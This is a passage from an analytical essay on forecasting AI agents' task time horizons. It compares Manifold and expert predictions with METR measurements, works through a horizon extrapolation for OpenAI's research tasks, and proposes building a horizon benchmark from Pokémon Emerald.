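Forecasts of METR's own measure have mostly been too cautious. Early in 2026, traders on Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* gave a 21 percent chance that the best 50 percent horizon, among models released by the end of August, would be 16 hours or more. The most popular bracket was 12 to 16 hours, at 36 percent. Extrapolating from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes, with a doubling every four months, would have given about 21 hours. METR then measured Mythos Preview at 16 hours at least, above the bracket that traders thought most likely. The result also showed a weakness in the question, which had separate brackets for 16 to 24 hours and for more than 24, although METR can't distinguish between them with its tasks.

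Experts can make the same mistake. In Planned Obsolescence (2026), a researcher at METR wrote that their software forecasts for the year, made on 14 January, already seemed "much too conservative" by February.

A forecast for models that answer without writing out their reasoning was further off. Researchers had used data from 2019 to April 2026 to predict that the 50 percent horizon of such models could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that Astra, released in September 2026, probably already had a horizon of 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly all the tasks, but even the bottom of the full range, 8 minutes, is above the 7 minutes predicted for 2028.

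These examples are few, and people are more likely to write about forecasts that failed, but they suggest that extending a long-run trend gives dates that are too late when progress has recently sped up. Naam's evidence suggests that extending the trend gives dates that are too early for real work, because OpenAI's 80 percent horizon on its own tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than extending METR's chart would predict.

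### When the method is usable

The method requires tasks from the same domain as the target, reliable human completion times for them, and a target length within the range the tasks cover. OpenAI's research tasks come fairly close to meeting these conditions, so they can serve as a worked example of forecasting when agents will complete tasks of 4 to 8 hours more often than not.

The midpoints of the two ranges on a logarithmic scale are 2.8 and 5.7 hours. Fitting METR's curve to the two success rates using these midpoints gives a 50 percent horizon of about 51 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October. That is 1.4 doublings in seven months, or one every five months. At that rate, the horizon would reach 5.7 hours after another 1.35 doublings, in about May 2027.

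A line fitted to the log-odds of the 4-to-8-hour success rate alone crosses 50% in late January. This date differs from the one based on horizon growth because the fitted curve became shallower between March and October, so success on the longer tasks rose faster than horizon growth implies. With data from only those two months, neither date is much more reliable than the other. The human times are also OpenAI's estimates, and its researchers may give agents harder work as the agents improve.

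None of the long games meets all the conditions today, but a tester could build a suitable set of tasks from one game. In *Pokémon Emerald*, the tester could save the game at many points and time people who are new to it on stretches of 20 minutes, one hour, 3 hours and 10 hours. Agents would then attempt the same stretches, and the fitted curve would give a horizon in hours of *Emerald*. Tracking that horizon across several models would give a doubling time for the game. A forecast for the full game would still extrapolate beyond the longest stretch, and the robot-arm results show that success can drop suddenly as pieces are joined.
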